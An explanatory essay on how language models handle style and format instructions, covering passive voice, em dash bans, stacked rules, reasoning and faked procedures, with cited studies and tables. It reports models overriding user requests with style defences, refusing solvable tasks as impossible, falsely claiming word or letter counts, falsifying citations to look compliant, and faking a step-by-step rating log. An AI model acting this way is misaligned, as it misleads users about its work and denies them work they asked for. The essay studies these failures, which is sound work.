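A model that defends its style choices can often cite good advice. Towson University's writing guide recommends the passive when the doer of an action is unknown or unimportant, when the writer wants to stress the action, and for sentence variety. In the gallery story, for example, "The lock had been pried loose" focuses on the evidence and leaves out the thief, which suits a detective story. Changing it to "someone had pried the lock loose" adds no information.

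LFM-2's edits don't consistently fit this defence, though it would be reasonable for some of the passives the model kept. The model was more likely to keep a passive when the agent was missing, but it followed no consistent rule. It kept "The emergency exit had been propped open with a brick", then wrote in the next sentence that someone had wiped the brick clean, although the same unknown person presumably did both. It also kept the passive in the sentence about Crane's staff vetting the guests, where the story names the agent.

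Repetition can also be deliberate, as it was for the blogger, but only the writer who chose it can use that as a defence. When a user has asked for varied sentence lengths, as in the street-tree example, the model can't make sentences of equal length deliberate by describing an effect they might have.

A model can break a rule about frequency even when it can defend each instance. Craft allows one or two "not" constructions in a piece, so the model may have been right that a particular one worked. But if it defends every instance this way, it can end up with twenty per thousand words. The user is complaining about the total, so defending a single phrase doesn't answer the complaint.

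### Why good general advice doesn't settle a specific request

General style advice describes what usually works when a writer knows nothing else about the task, but a specific request adds information. A user who wants every passive converted may be preparing a grammar exercise or writing for readers who struggle with passives. The reason often isn't clear from the request, and the user shouldn't have to give one before the model follows a harmless instruction.

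Towson's guide recommends the passive where "the writer wishes" to emphasise the action or to vary the sentences. The user is responsible for the text, so the guide leaves that choice to the user. A model that cites the guide to override a request for active voice leaves out the condition that the writer must want the passive.

General advice is also easy to find for either voice, so its truth doesn't show that the model chose well. The Government of British Columbia's *Exercise nine*, part of a plain-language course, warns that passive sentences tend to be longer and less clear about who is acting. That is as true as Towson's advice, and a model can quote whichever source supports the voice it has already used.

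Following the request also saves the user work when the model is right about style. The model can write the active version and add that one sentence might read better in the passive, which gives the user both the text they asked for and the advice. If the model overrides the request, the user has to notice the deviation, reject the argument for it and ask again, and a confident defence makes them less likely to notice.

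The argument has limits. Someone who asks only for "better" prose invites the model to use its judgement, and it can then sensibly follow general advice. In harder cases, how much weight a model should give to a user's preferences depends partly on its developer's rules. A user's instructions can also conflict, as when they ask for every sentence in the active voice and no change to the facts. The gallery story doesn't identify who would fail to solve the case, so to make that sentence active the model would have to invent someone or use a vague "nobody". The model can reasonably leave the sentence passive if it tells the user, who can then supply the missing agent or accept the exception.

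## Banned letters, words and punctuation

Checking a text for a banned character requires no counting or judgment, yet models have broken such bans for years. The best-known example is the em dash, the long dash that writers use in place of commas, colons or brackets.

### The em dash

By 2025 many readers took an em dash as a sign that a machine had written the text. *Who will speak for the em dash?* (Crick, 2026) traces the nickname "ChatGPT hyphen" to March 2025, when a commenter complained about a fashion brand's advertising copy and a podcast picked up the phrase. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) reports that in May 2026 social media users accused Nike of using AI because a post about a tennis player contained one. People who write with ChatGPT therefore have a practical reason to ban the dash.

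For a long time, ChatGPT often kept using em dashes after users told it not to. In *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user says ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed that it had understood and saved a ban on em dashes in all responses, then kept using them in the same conversation. Another user selected a sentence containing an em dash and asked ChatGPT to remove or replace the dash, but the new sentence still had one. A third offered a prompt that cast ChatGPT as a student whose professor fails any paper with an em dash, and admitted that this was ridiculous but said it sometimes worked.

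ChatGPT's confirmations were promises about future replies, not false claims that existing text complied. They mislead in much the same way, since they give the user less reason to check the next reply. Nobody in the thread quotes ChatGPT arguing that the dash reads better, so the thread is evidence that ChatGPT ignored the instruction and broke its promises, but not that it claimed the result was an improvement.

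OpenAI acknowledged the problem when it released a new model on 12 November 2025. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), described the model as better at following instructions. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo conceded that custom instructions, the preferences users can set for all their chats, hadn't always worked: "you told it not to use em dashes and it still did". Simo promised that custom instructions would now hold across a conversation.

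Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that if users ban em dashes in their custom instructions, ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reported that some users replied with examples of ChatGPT still using them. OpenAI had made ChatGPT write an apology for "ruining the em dash", and the apology contained one, although Gizmodo doesn't say whether the prompt had banned it. OpenAI's post on Threads, which Heise's *Sam Altman* quotes, claimed only that ChatGPT was "better at not using em dashes" when custom instructions forbid them, which fits the users' replies better than Altman's claim does.

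More recent counts measure models' default style instead of their obedience to a ban. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, found that GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT appeared. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that Graphite gave every model one fixed prompt and didn't ask it to suppress any habits. A model that rarely uses em dashes will usually pass a test of a ban on them even if it ignores the ban, so these figures don't show that bans now work.

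Banning a habit that the model still has would be a better test. Druck found that descriptions of what things aren't are 12 times as common in GPT-6 Astra's writing as in human writing, and Craft struggled to remove this habit from a novel. Franzen reports that 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns appear at least twice as often in Claude Opus 5.5's articles as in human-written ones.

### Why a banned habit comes back

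The forum user's ban failed within a single conversation, and Simo also mentioned personalities that "drifted as the conversation went on". Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested a likely cause in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. Each trial began with a user's instruction for the whole conversation, such as to always answer "USA" or to write in a casual voice with emoji. Up to 50 prewritten turns followed, in which the assistant always broke the instruction, for example by answering "EU" or writing like a formal academic. The model then answered a new question itself.

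Camassa and Shiller tested 13 models on 16 instructions and recorded how often the final answer followed the instruction instead of the pattern. The table gives averages over all conversation lengths for six of the models. A "full response" means a translation, code, or an answer in a set voice.

| Model | Followed instruction, fixed answer | Followed instruction, full response | Contrary turns at which full-response rate reached 50% or less |
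|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% | 22 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 57% | 43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% | 1 |

A language model is first trained to continue text, and it chooses each token based on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Thirty replies full of em dashes are strong evidence that the next reply will contain them too, while the ban is only one sentence of evidence against it. Each lapse therefore makes another more likely. A complaint from the user restates the ban but leaves the earlier replies in place, so starting a new conversation should help more than complaining again.

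The experiment can explain why a habit keeps returning after the first lapse, but not why the first lapse happens, because the researchers wrote the lapses. Adding turns also moved the instruction further back, so the design doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of distance from the instruction. None of the instructions Camassa and Shiller list concerned punctuation.

Em dashes would probably return more slowly than a fixed answer does, because they occur in varied prose. In a follow-up with three models, sorting each question into "science" or "humanities" was about as fragile as repeating a fixed word, even though the model had to read the question to sort it. Writing a few varied sentences on an unrelated topic held up at least as well as the full responses. Apparently the variety of the output mattered, not attention to the question.

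Some models were much more likely to follow instructions that agreed with their training. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of the fixed-answer instructions that agreed with its training, such as saying that the earth is round, and 6% of those that went against it. Across all models, the gap averaged 12 percentage points for fixed answers and 4 for full responses. If style habits behave like these trained preferences, a ban on part of the default style will be harder to sustain than an instruction that agrees with that style.

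Camassa and Shiller also asked each model, just before the last question, whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. On fixed-answer instructions, the models predicted correctly 83.5% of the time, and when they were wrong, they more often underestimated their compliance. Llama 3.3 70B predicted compliance in only 14% of trials, though it nearly always complied. ChatGPT's assurances about the em dash were too optimistic, but they may have been only polite replies to a request, whereas this experiment asked for a prediction. Asking for a prediction also changed how some models behaved, making GPT-5.2 more compliant and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less.

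### Bans among other rules

A user who bans a word often sets other rules. Vasileva gave 15 models between one and twelve rules at a time, drawn from 36 types that a program can check. One sample prompt requests a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The program that generated the main prompts discarded combinations it could identify as contradictory.

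With one rule, the models complied 70.7% of the time. As Vasileva added more, the pass rate for each rule fell by about 8% of its previous value:

pass rate per rule = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of rules

When given eight rules, the models kept each one about 41% of the time and kept all eight in 5.7% of replies. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, passed 98.4% of single-rule prompts, but it kept every rule less than half the time once prompts had seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models dropped below half at three rules or fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which can probably follow more rules at once.

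Vasileva's models beat the independence baseline, the product of the rules' separate pass rates, by 26 percentage points with one rule, 14 with four and about one with twelve. With one rule there is nothing to multiply, so the two figures should agree, and the gap must come from the baseline itself. The baseline appears to use each rule's average pass rate across all prompts, including those with many rules, where every rule fails more often. Vasileva also attributes the surplus to base rates, not to any special effort by the models.

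The correlations between failures are better evidence that the rules fail almost independently, because Vasileva calculated them with the number of rules held fixed. The average correlation between two rules was 0.067, where 0 means no link and 1 means the two always fail together. The pairs with high correlations depended on the same feature of the text. For example, the correlation between an exact sentence count and an acrostic was 0.50, because a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks both.

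Bans on single words held up best when combined with other rules. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when it was the only rule and 90% of the time overall. Compliance with a ban on digits fell from 99% to 83%. Banned letters were much harder to avoid, with compliance at 47% alone and 51% overall. Banning a common letter rules out a large part of the vocabulary rather than a single word.

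Giving three models five tries at each prompt helped only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent, because a model tended to fail the same prompts each time. Those tries came without feedback, unlike the retries in the 75-word hospital system, where a program identified the error.

### Breaking a letter ban openly or silently

Vasileva sorted 5,267 failures to avoid a banned letter by how they happened. Some models used the letter in the text itself. Others used it while restating the rule, for example by saying that the text must have no letter "k". A third group declined the task and explained why, and the program marked these replies as failures because the explanation contained the letter.

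| Model | Letter in the text itself | Letter in restating the rule | Declined and explained | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 0 | 443 | 493 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 34 | 0 | 397 | 431 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 50 | 58 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 156 | 32 | 1 | 189 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 72 | 46 | 28 | 146 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 144 | 3 | 56 | 204 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 0 | 0 | 511 |
| All 15 models | 4,022 | 210 | 989 | 5,267 |

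The remaining 46 failures, one of them Gemini's, came from the way the program handled capital letters.

GPT-5.2's failures were far easier for users to notice than Claude 4.6 Opus's, because a user who receives a refusal knows that they don't have the text they asked for, but may never notice one stray "k" in an essay. However, Claude 4.6 Opus failed much less often on nearly the same set of prompts.

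Refusals can also mislead. Across all types of rule, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro declined about half of the solvable prompts that they failed. A model that calls such a task impossible admits that it hasn't complied but gives the wrong reason, and the user may give up on a request that another attempt or another model could meet.

The table can't show how many of the other failures were silent, because it has no category for a model that breaks the rule and admits it. Vasileva's program also scored only the text between two answer markers, so it would normally have missed an admission placed outside them. Some of the 156 essays from Claude 4.6 Opus may therefore have come with an admission.

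In the text, 71% of breaches came in the first fifth of the response. The banned letters ranked between fifth and fifteenth in frequency in English, so a writer who ignored the ban would normally use one within the first few lines. The timing suggests that models often failed to apply the ban from the start, rather than following it at first and slipping back into habit late in a conversation.

An earlier version of the test scored the whole reply. Some models wrote an essay without the letter "j" and then added a note that they had avoided the letter "j". The note was true of the essay, but it broke the rule, which banned the letter from the entire response. Such notes caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's letter failures in that version, though most users would probably forgive them.

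Vasileva also wrote prompts that no text could satisfy, such as a ban on "e" combined with a requirement to include "telephone". Models almost always included the required word and broke the letter ban. No reply passed any of these prompts. Vasileva calls this "zero hallucinated compliance", but it describes the program's verdicts, and a model could still have told the user that it had kept both rules.

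### What obeying a ban can cost

A model that obeys a ban may produce a worse answer. For *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues asked seven models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work, with and without an added sentence like "Do not use any commas in your response." They tested eight bans: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", connecting words such as "however", and two combinations of these. Language models compared the answers in pairs and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic.

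The bans reduced these ratings by 14% to 48%, depending on the model and the judge. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues checked compliance for two of the models, which followed the bans about 94% and 96% of the time, so noncompliance doesn't explain the loss. The usefulness of the banned character doesn't explain it either. An explanation of vaccines hardly needs a semicolon, yet banning semicolons lowered the ratings of Llama 3.1 8B by 26% and Qwen 2.5 7B by 42%. Telling Qwen to skip openings such as "Certainly!" cut its answers from 448 words to 113 on average.

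Ten people with scientific or technical training rated 960 pairs from three models without knowing which answer was which. Their scores for comprehensiveness fell by 17% for Mistral 7B, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen, close to the automated ratings. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that information scores fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as scores for conciseness and readability, and conclude that the answers lost real content. Those ratios leave out correctness, which the study lists as an information criterion, and including it lowers them to between 1.3 and 2.0.

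The conclusion still holds, but the raters also gave the shorter answers lower scores for conciseness, which suggests that a general preference for fuller answers affected all their scores.

A second check split the unrestricted answers into separate factual claims and looked for each one in the restricted answers, which contained about half of them. Some of that loss is probably ordinary variation between two answers to the same question. For example, when Mistral couldn't use lists, its answers grew by about 5% but contained only 59% of the original claims.

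The models could write longer answers under the same bans if they worked in two steps. For ten of the questions, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had each model answer freely and then rewrite the answer without commas or without "the". The table shows the length of each kind of answer as a share of the unrestricted answer's length.

| Model | Ban included in the question | Free answer, then rewrite |
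|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

Banning "the" cut Qwen's explanation of vaccines from 402 words to 55, and the two-step prompt brought it back up to 323. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the loss a planning failure, in which the ban leads the model to choose a short kind of answer before it starts writing. But the two-step prompt also told the model to keep the answer comprehensive, which could explain part of the recovery. Length also doesn't measure quality, and both of Qwen's restricted versions mostly just drop the article, leaving phrases such as "prompting immune system".

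The drop in ratings seems to come largely from instruction tuning. The same bans changed the ratings of base models, the versions before that training, by −8% for Llama, +7% for Qwen and −11% for Mistral, compared with −26%, −48% and −17% after it. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that tuned models learn a few templates for a good answer and give a minimal answer when a rule blocks those templates. The base models' ratings also had less room to fall, since their unrestricted answers scored about 6 out of 10 while the tuned models' scored 8 or 9. And a base model that ignores a ban doesn't lose quality because of it. For Mistral, the difference is small enough that these two factors might explain most of it.

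So when a model breaks a comma ban and defends its answer as fuller, the claim could be true. But the evidence comes mostly from small, older models, so a current model's defense would need evidence that the ban makes its own answers less detailed. The two-step results also weaken the excuse, because a model that can draft freely and then remove the commas may be able to keep the detail and still follow the ban.

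A user who sees only one answer is badly placed to judge a model's claim that obeying the instruction would have made the answer worse. When a language model scored Llama's restricted answers on their own, the average loss was 3.5%, but when it scored them beside the unrestricted versions, the loss was 23.4%. A short answer can read well until the reader sees what it left out. A model that has written only one version can't make that comparison either, so its claim is a guess.

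## When reasoning before answering makes compliance worse

Early experiments found that models broke more of the user's rules when they wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, even though this gave them room to list the rules, plan around them and check a draft. Later experiments found that reasoning improves compliance with some rules and worsens it with others, and that a model sometimes satisfies a rule by changing the facts.

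### Lower scores after thinking step by step

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models answer the same requests both directly and after being told to think step by step "about the constraints and conditions in the instruction". The requests came from IFEval, with loose scoring, and from ComplexBench, a harder set of 1,150 instructions in which a model that fails one rule also fails every rule that depends on it. The table gives the percentage of rules that six of the models followed.

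| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, step by step | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |

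Of the 13 models with listed IFEval scores, only Mixtral improved. Every model did worse on ComplexBench.

The losses were much smaller for models with built-in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.4 points lower on IFEval with its thinking mode on, a difference of about three of the test's 834 rules. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3, though the two also differ in other training. On ComplexBench the gaps were 0.8 and 0.1 points. All these models are now old, and the largest drops came from models that reasoned only because they were prompted to. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) reports that longer reasoning and training aimed at reasoning also often reduced compliance on maths problems with added user constraints.

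### Four patterns, and two weak examples

Li and colleagues read through the IFEval replies and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench and found four patterns. Reasoning helped with layout, such as producing valid JSON (a structured data format), and with precise rules about wording, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed simple limits, or when it added extra material to be helpful and broke a rule by doing so.

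In one case where reasoning helped, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to end a cover letter with a phone number and nothing after it. It added a full stop when it answered without reasoning, but when it reasoned first, it noted that the number had to be the last text and left the full stop off.

Li and colleagues' example of a model forgetting a simple limit is a hotel advertisement. The user banned commas and also told Claude to repeat "the exact entire request above" before answering. With reasoning, Claude broke the comma ban, and Li and colleagues conclude that planning the content distracted it. But Claude's reasoning included a reminder to avoid commas, so it hadn't forgotten the rule. The only comma in its answer comes from the last sentence of the user's request, which asked for the repetition. Claude copied that sentence along with the rest, and Li and colleagues corrected the answer by removing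 it, then used the result as a model example. Claude seems to have misjudged how much of the request to repeat.

Li and colleagues' example of a harmful addition is even weaker. Claude had to write a haiku about a yacht, in Italian only, with at least four uses of "n" and no commas. The haiku follows every rule, but they count it as a failure because the reasoning before it contains commas. They say elsewhere that they scored only the answers, so this may be an exception, but if the scoring often included the reasoning, part of the measured drop in compliance isn't real. A clearer case is a model that adds English text to a reply that must be entirely in another language. They mention this pattern but don't print an example.

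### Does the model lose sight of the rule?

Li and colleagues looked for a cause in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. The weights at each step add up to 1. The team measured how much weight fell on the words stating the user's rules:

constraint attention = total weight on the rules' tokens ÷ number of those tokens

They averaged this over the whole answer and compared the runs with and without reasoning. In the two small models for which they plot the difference, attention to the rules was usually lower after reasoning, and it fell most on requests where reasoning made the result worse.

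The overall fall in attention is partly due to the added tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly over 100 tokens, each would get a weight of 0.01. After another 300 tokens of reasoning, each would get 0.0025, although the model would still give the rule the same weight as any other text. The reasoning may also restate the rule, and this measure ignores attention to the restatement. The contrast between better and worse results is stronger evidence, because the length of the reasoning had little effect on whether it helped. Even so, low attention may accompany the failures without causing them.

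*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) uses a similar measure but adjusts it for the rules' share of the whole context, which deals with most of the arithmetic problem. It also reports that models reasoning step by step often solve a problem but miss an output requirement, such as a unit, while models answering directly more often get the solution wrong. That pattern could appear even if reasoning had no effect on compliance, because when a model makes fewer mistakes in its solutions, missed output requirements become a larger share of its remaining errors.

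### Remedies

Li and colleagues tried four remedies. Putting a few corrected examples in the prompt gave mixed results, and cut Llama 3.1 70B's IFEval score from 77.3% to 44.5%. Letting the model decide whether to reason helped on ComplexBench, but the models chose to reason too often. Training a separate classifier for each model to make that decision gave the most consistent gains. The fourth remedy was to have the model check its draft against the rules and correct it. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's IFEval score from 79.5% to 87.6%, but lowered scores for some of the smallest models, and for most models on ComplexBench.

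The team measured these gains against reasoning on every request. The classifier looks less useful when compared with never reasoning, since 10 of the 13 models scored higher on IFEval by answering directly. Some of those gaps are small, and the classifier's scores come from only half the requests. Reviewing the draft beat answering directly for seven of the 13 models, including three of the five with the highest direct scores. Those top five models all did better with a review than with reasoning alone, so for simple rules and capable models, checking the finished text seems to provide a benefit that planning doesn't.

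### Which rules gain and which lose

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, made a cleaner comparison by switching built-in reasoning on and off in the same models and scoring only the final answers. In five Qwen3 models, reasoning lowered the share of answers that followed every rule in the IFEval prompt by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. In four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, the share rose by up to 3.3 points or stayed the same. Although the average changes were small, between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse for Qwen3.

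Whether reasoning helped or hurt compliance depended on the type of rule. In the Qwen3 models, compliance rose by 5.3 points on five types of rule that require counting or coordination, such as a minimum word count or a cap on one letter. It fell by 8.5 points on nine types that require an exact form, such as no commas, all lowercase or a fixed ending. Senthil Kumar grouped the rules after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in those models partly results from the grouping. The four Hunyuan models are a better test, and all showed the same split, with gains of 10.6 to 20.1 points on the first group and losses of 5.3 to 9.6 on the second.

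Longer answers explain much of the loss in compliance, because each extra sentence is another chance to use a forbidden comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss on exact-form rules shrank to about two points.

Instructions to use a fixed ending and to repeat the request are both in the group where reasoning made compliance worse, although Li and colleagues use one of each as an example of reasoning helping. The patterns they describe can happen in a single reply, but they give no counts to show which rules gain on average.

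Senthil Kumar also prints two cases in which a small Qwen3 model planned to follow a rule, broke it and then reported success. In one, the model had to write a staff evaluation form using the letter "i" fewer than six times. In its reasoning, it checked the planned headings letter by letter, made several mistakes and counted five. The full form it then wrote contains the letter 69 times, but the model added "Total 'i' count: 5 (under 6)" at the end. In the other, the model planned two poems of 150 words each and labelled the result "Word count: 300", but the text had 247 words.

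Both notes are false claims of compliance. The reasoning suggests that each model took the figure from its plan and presented it as a count of the finished text. Reasoning can therefore make a false claim more likely by supplying a precise number before the text is written.

### Describing a word without the obvious words

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the words printed on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian cards to gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The prompt banned the listed words and any others with the same root, and limited each description to 30 words. With reasoning, 97.4% of descriptions followed the word bans, compared with 72.2% without it. Reasoning cut the share containing a listed word itself from 16.0% to 1.0%.

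Other differences between the two modes may have contributed. OpenAI trained this model to reason, so running it without reasoning is unusual, and the smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 91.2% with no reasoning. Candussio and colleagues also applied a repetition penalty in the reasoning runs only, to stop long outputs from looping. Such a penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, usually including those in the prompt, which lists the forbidden words. Even when the prompt didn't list them, descriptions met the rules more often with reasoning on (34.0% against 24.7%). It is therefore unclear how much of the 25-point gap comes from the reasoning itself.

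The extra compliance didn't make the descriptions better clues. When Gemma guessed the target word, its ten most likely answers included the right one for 16.5% of the descriptions written with reasoning and 18.6% of those written without it.

### Journal articles that were conference papers

*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) tested a rule about content. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had to list ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The journal requirement was deliberately awkward because much of the best-known work in these areas appeared at conferences. The prompt also required an entry in every field, including volume and page numbers, and banned any explanation. Twenty students looked up the 250 records from each condition.

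| Result | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly broke the journal rule | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Altered a real paper's details to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented the paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

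The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others. The 8.0% comes from Niimi's count of 20 invented records, although the study's table of error rates gives 8.8%.

With little or no reasoning, the models usually listed a real conference paper and named the conference, so a reader could see that it broke the rule. With reasoning, they did this far less often but falsified more records. In one run with reasoning, a model listed a NeurIPS conference paper on Autoformer, a forecasting model, as an article in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* and invented a volume, an issue and page numbers for it.

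Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace open violations with distortions that are harder to detect. The table supports a milder claim. Altered and invented records rose by only about a seventh as much as open violations fell for GPT-5.2, and by three tenths as much for Gemini. Most of the improvement was real, because the models found more journal articles that exist, though some of those records had small errors.

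Niimi suggests calling the distortions "constraint-based sycophancy", since the model keeps up an appearance of compliance at the expense of the truth. That fits the broad definition of sycophancy, but the prompt left little room for honesty. A model could signal doubt only through a confidence score for each record, and Niimi doesn't report those scores. But the strict format was the same with and without reasoning, so it can't explain the whole effect.

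### How the results fit together

These findings are compatible if reasoning mainly helps with choices that a model can settle before it starts its answer. A Taboo description is so short that a model can draft it in full, check it and copy it out. A model can also decide whether a paper belongs on the list before it writes the record. But a comma ban in a long essay applies to every sentence, and a model can't plan them all in advance. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly, but it fits the smaller losses that Senthil Kumar found when comparing answers of similar length.

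The tests also measure different things. If Niimi had checked only whether each record looked like a journal article, GPT-5.2's success rate with reasoning would have been 86.8% instead of 65.2%. IFEval, like that looser check, doesn't test whether a reply is true.

The limit on output length affects scores too. In *ComplexIF* (2026), another test of instruction following, GPT-OSS 120B's average output grew from 767 tokens at low reasoning effort to 4,088 at high effort. If a model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the test scores its reply as empty, even if the model would have followed the instructions.

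Stronger general ability doesn't remove the problem. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that made the instruction-following test IFBench, reported in May that a Grok model with reasoning on had the best score, 82.9%. The leading Claude models scored only 54% to 59%, even though Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of a broad ability index.

### What the written reasoning can show

A model may forget a rule during planning, consider it and decide not to follow it, or follow it by falsifying something else. Written reasoning is better evidence for some of these failures than for others.

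If a model has forgotten a rule, the rule will be missing from its reasoning. A model told to write a paragraph on street trees in active voice, for example, might plan sentences about heat, rain and dust without mentioning active voice. The omission is only a clue, because a model can follow a rule without writing about it. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used such clues to sort failures in which a user's message conflicted with an earlier, higher-ranking instruction about form. When the two were adjacent, Qwen3.6-35B mostly recognised both and wrongly followed the user. With unrelated conversation in between, it increasingly left the earlier instruction out of its reasoning or misstated it. The same failure can therefore have different causes in short and long conversations.

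The most direct evidence that a model weighed a rule and set it aside is reasoning that names the rule and argues against it. For the street trees, the model might write that the passive keeps attention on the trees. Such reasoning is also a likely source of claims that breaking the rule improved the answer, because the model has its argument ready before it answers. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that models produce this kind of self-justifying reasoning when preferences from training clash with their instructions. The written argument may not be the real cause of the choice. None of the failures that Li and colleagues or Senthil Kumar print shows a model arguing against a rule in its reasoning.

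In most of their examples, the model's reasoning includes the rule and a plan to follow it, yet the answer still breaks it. The reasoning may also contain a miscount, but the breach itself is visible only in the answer.

Falsification is the hardest of these to find because the answer passes any check for compliance with the rule. Readers could spot it in the reasoning if the model noted that a paper came from a conference and then chose a journal for it. But the model might just state the false journal as fact there too. Niimi didn't analyse the reasoning, and points out that some providers hide it from users. Detecting the change usually means comparing the answer with an outside source, or with the original text if the task was an edit, as when Qwen3.5 Flash added police to the gallery story.

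## Changed procedures reported as done

A reader can check a finished text against a word limit or a ban on commas. Other instructions specify a procedure, such as choosing each word by a set method or rereading a file before starting. The finished text may look the same whether or not the model followed the procedure, so the user depends largely on the model's report.

Two user reports from 2026 describe models that changed a procedure and presented it as done. The same person probably wrote both, since the report on ChatGPT mentions an earlier post about a model that took a shortcut to avoid repeated work. This makes them weaker evidence than two unconnected complaints.

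### A story chosen one word at a time

A user of the forum LessWrong wanted ChatGPT to write prose that Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, would take for human work. The user's idea was to keep ChatGPT away from its most likely sentences by making it consider every word separately. This became a public challenge to get a story of at least 400 words out of a model with the following procedure:

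1. Think of two different words that might come next.
2. Rate each word from 0 to 100 for how much it sounds like Robert E. Howard, the creator of Conan.
3. Rate each word in the same way for Edgar Allan Poe.
4. Add each word's two ratings, use the word with the higher total, and repeat.

The model also had to log its choices, which means 1,600 ratings for 400 words. In one step of a log that a commenter later obtained, "survivor" scored 60 and 84 for the two authors and "mariner" scored 91 and 68, so "mariner" won 159 to 144.

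The order matters because each pair of candidates should follow from the words already chosen, so an unexpected winner can change the story's direction. If the model writes the story first and adds the ratings afterwards, the ratings don't affect the story and the user gets the default style.

The user reports that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, did this under many versions of the prompt. It gave "teaspoons" 93 for resemblance to Howard and "relics" only 43, and it gave the non-word "RON'S—HE" 65 for Howard and 95 for Poe. These numbers show that the ratings were worthless, but they are weaker evidence about the order, because a model could also rate carelessly while choosing one word at a time.

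ChatGPT sometimes took other shortcuts, such as drawing words from a list it had rated in advance or filling in ready-made sentence patterns. When a version of the procedure called for a coin flip, it didn't use a random number generator unless the user told it to. It sometimes stopped early because the story was bad, although the user had said that nonsense was acceptable. Having ChatGPT restate the instructions before it began didn't help, and warning it about the specific failure didn't always work.

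The user blames training that rewards a model's text regardless of how the model produced it. That is plausible wherever the judge sees only the result. A commenter's simpler explanation was that 1,600 real ratings required more tokens than the model would use in one reply. Both explanations could be true, but only the commenter's implies that smaller batches should help.

### Later attempts

Commenters had more success than the user. One told the model to use "a fast agent", a separate, quicker model, to produce the words and ratings at each step. This seemed to work, though the agent handled the words in batches and the commenter couldn't confirm that it had chosen them in sequence. The model also replaced some text at the end so the story wouldn't end mid-dialogue. The procedure doesn't allow a final edit, though the commenter found this one reasonable, as most readers would.

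Another commenter asked Claude Opus 5 for 25 words at a time, and its written reasoning covered every word. When asked, the model still said it had cheated, but the commenter didn't believe the confession.

A third gave the task to Claude Fable 5, which, after some thinking, returned a story about a cursed crown and a log of 400 entries. Claude pointed out steps where it had supposedly followed the ratings over its own taste. At entry 31, for example, it said it had chosen "crept" over "strode" because "strode" sounded too little like Poe. Claude said the resulting mixture of the two authors "wasn't planned".

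Claude also wrote that a cheated log can be recognised by its "loser" candidates, which are "always strawmen". It said its own losers were often words it would have preferred, such as "sepulcher" and "throne".

### Drafting first and looking for better words

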